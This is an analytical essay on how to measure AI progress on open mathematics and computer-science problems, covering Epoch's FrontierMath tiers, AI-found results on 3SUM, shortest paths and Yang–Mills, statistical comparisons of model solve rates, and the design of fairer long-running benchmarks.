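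Epoch's tiers allow a partial test of whether advance ratings predict which problems AI will solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) counts ten solutions among 49 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

| Tier | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | 1 of 6 | 17% |
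| Breakthrough | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The success rate is 20% for the two lower tiers combined and 22% for the two upper tiers. The ratings show no sign of predicting success, though the upper tiers have only nine problems, too few to rule it out. He counts one major advance as solved, whereas M23 and the voting problem would make two. Moving one problem between tiers doesn't change the conclusion.

### Two results from October

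There is unusually good evidence that researchers had worked on the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths problems before the hypotheses about them were refuted. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and methods from 1962 take about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had made both methods slightly faster, but never enough to lower the exponent. They came to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to explain why they had also failed to find faster methods for many other problems.

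*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the running-time exponents for the two problems from 2 and 3 to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps. The result matters because it shows that the old exponents were not a limit.

The new method computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices without computing the whole product. It adapts a 1982 algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. They cite a dozen papers from 1976 to 2018 that sped up the computation of shortest paths by smaller factors.

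An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, which depend on a related problem being hard. Nobody had chosen the hypotheses as a target, but the model found the fast algorithm in a session with 16 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with the two computer scientists, who simplified and strengthened it. The token count excludes any other sessions in which the model found nothing, so it isn't an estimate of how many tokens such a result takes on average.

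The Yang–Mills proof shows why someone should fix the exact statement of a problem before using it as a test. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts, and physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem asks for a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (a "mass gap"). In late October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half, with a Lean version, but the mass gap is still open.

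In early November, five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross were checking whether the submission's Lean definitions matched the standard ones. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

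Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) notes that the proof builds in part on papers by Tadeusz Balaban, who made progress on the four-dimensional case in the late 1980s. Those papers show that the problem was hard enough to occupy a specialist for years. They also mean that the model started partway to the solution, and nobody has estimated how much of the work was already done.

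### Two of 68 against none of 68

The best controlled evidence for the same-budget claim comes from FrontierMath Erdős. Given one $300 attempt at each of its 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra solved two, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

These counts alone are very weak evidence. The models had the same result on 66 conjectures, so only the other two provide evidence of which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two conjectures, and the same model would solve both half the time. The two-sided p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large between equally good models, is therefore 0.5, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

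The repeated runs make it less likely that Astra's results were luck. Astra also succeeded in all five later attempts on conjecture #74 and all three on #126, each for less than $300. The comparison with Sol excludes Astra's two original successes, because they were the reason for looking at these conjectures. That leaves six attempts on #74 (five by Astra, one by Sol) and four on #126 (three by Astra, one by Sol), and Sol's attempt was the only failure on each. If both models had the same chance of success on a given conjecture, the single failure would be Sol's one time in six on #74 and one time in four on #126. The chance of both is 1 in 24, or about 4%.

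Three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, also failed once on each conjecture. If all five models were equally likely to succeed, the chance that all the failures would come from the four models other than Astra is 1 in 126 for #74 and 1 in 35 for #126, or about 1 in 4,400 for both. Astra also didn't rely on a single lucky idea. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its solutions contain three distinct arguments for each conjecture.

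Astra's lead doesn't come from a larger token allowance either. Its tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so Sol gets about twice as many for $300. However, the later runs used larger budgets and varied set-ups, which makes the comparison less controlled.

Astra is therefore probably better than Sol on these two conjectures. Running Sol five more times on each would cost at most $3,000, and if every attempt failed, luck would no longer be a serious explanation for the difference. Even then, the results would be little evidence of how Astra and Sol compare on the other 66.

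Less controlled comparisons also suggest that newer models can solve harder problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a problem he had left open after proving a weaker theorem in 2016. GPT-5.5 made little progress when he tried it on the problem, but about a month later OpenAI sent him a proof from a newer model. Nobody matched the budgets or instructions, however, so the newer model may have succeeded partly because it had far more computing power.

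### A better test

A sound test would follow these steps.

1. Choose the problems and publish them before running any model. Several specialists should independently rate each problem's difficulty and notability, and record how many serious attempts they know of. Each formal statement should get its review at this stage, so that no one has to strengthen it after a proof arrives, as happened with Yang–Mills.
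2. Include several levels of difficulty. If two models both score zero, the test can't tell them apart, so a good set would also contain many problems harder than those in *OEIS Open* and easier than those in FrontierMath Erdős.
3. Freeze the budget, instructions, tools and library of papers. The evaluator should record tokens as well as dollars, since prices change.
4. Run the old models again alongside each new one, with several attempts per problem, and include at least one old model with downloadable weights.
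5. Report every attempt. Quanta Magazine describes an early example from 2025, in which mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.
6. Treat unsolved problems as censored observations, and don't average only the successful runs.

Grading partial progress would let the evaluator learn more from failed attempts. *OpenProblemBench* uses four AI models to sort incomplete solutions into trivial, nontrivial and breakthrough progress. A long-running test would have to keep the same judges too, since a change in how they grade would look like a change in the ability of the AI being tested.

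### How many problems would it take?

Suppose an old model solves 3% of the problems and a new one solves 10%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the models' results are unrelated, the number of problems each must try is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.03)² ≈ 190.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. At $300 per attempt, testing two models would cost up to $114,000.

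The test can be smaller if both models try the same problems and the new model solves everything the old one does. The results then differ only on problems that the new model alone solves, and six of these are enough for a p-value below 0.05. If the share of problems solved rises from 3% to 10%, a test with about 110 problems has an 80% chance of including at least six. With the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, the chance is only about a third, so it would probably not detect this rise even in this favourable case.

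Detecting progress takes fewer problems when they are easier. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the solve rate from 30% to 50% takes about 90 problems. But success on easier problems wouldn't show that a model can solve harder ones, so each difficulty level needs enough problems of its own. Related problems, such as the seven about Sidon sets in FrontierMath Erdős, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

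Suitable open problems are scarce. By one account, 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to write open problems for Epoch, which accepted about 50. A set of 190 problems at a single high level of difficulty would need nearly four times as many as Epoch accepted.

### What goes wrong over several years

Even a well-designed problem set changes as people and AI systems solve its problems. Suppose a set contains 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones, and a model solves only the easy ones, for a score of 20%. If the curator then removes the solved problems, a better model that solves 8 of the 80 hard ones scores 10%, and AI seems to have got worse. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping solved problems in the score and reporting results for each difficulty level separately. Later tests can replace solved problems with new ones, but the evaluator must show that the new ones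 are equally hard. Running an old, unchanged model on both the old and new problems can help to match easy ones, but not hard ones, because the model solves none of them.

Keeping solved problems creates another difficulty, because their solutions enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out every conjecture solved before a new model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. That comparison is fair, but it removes the problems on which the models' scores differ. The 17 conjectures solved by late October include all five that Astra solved, and on the other 51, Astra and Sol both score zero.

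Secret problems would avoid this, but a problem that specialists have worked on for decades can't be secret. Access to the grading program raises a similar concern, because a developer that has it can test as many candidate solutions as it likes before announcing one. Epoch AI sells access to the grading programs for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

New results can also make old problems easier for everyone. Computer scientists had already shown how to turn a fast method for certain triangle problems in networks into fast methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and other tasks, so the new algorithm sped up many problems at once, including comparing two tree-shaped structures. On a test with ten of these problems, one idea might have produced ten solutions. But these conversions only work in one direction. Deciding whether any three of *n* points lie on a line is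 at least as hard as 3SUM, and the new algorithm doesn't speed it up.

The solution soon became simpler too. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. A model that finds a fast 3SUM algorithm in 2027 will have a much easier task than the model that found one in 2026.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by giving the old model the new papers. If it then solves a problem as often as the new model, the gain came from knowledge that anyone could use. If it still fails, the new model is probably better at using that knowledge. But a model may make better use of ideas it learned in training than of papers it has just been given. Grouping related problems and counting each group once would also help, but nobody can identify every link between problems in advance.

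Changes to the rules can also distort a series of results. On 27 June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. It later removed two problems because their verifiers might reject correct solutions, and another because any counterexample might be too large to check. These decisions may all be sensible, but a reader comparing March's success rate with October's needs both versions of the problem list and the failed attempts that are no longer displayed.

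The hardest issue to fix is that laboratories choose which problems to work on. If a laboratory moves from obscure problems to famous ones, its announcements will seem to show that AI is solving harder problems, even if the same model could have solved the famous ones earlier.

An outside group could draw problems at random from a published list and run every model on them, but it can't test models that companies keep to themselves. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an internal model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A laboratory could publish an encrypted list of target problems before testing such a model, then reveal the list with all the results. But the laboratory could try problems privately beforehand and list only those it had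 already solved, so an outsider would need to choose the problems and watch the runs.
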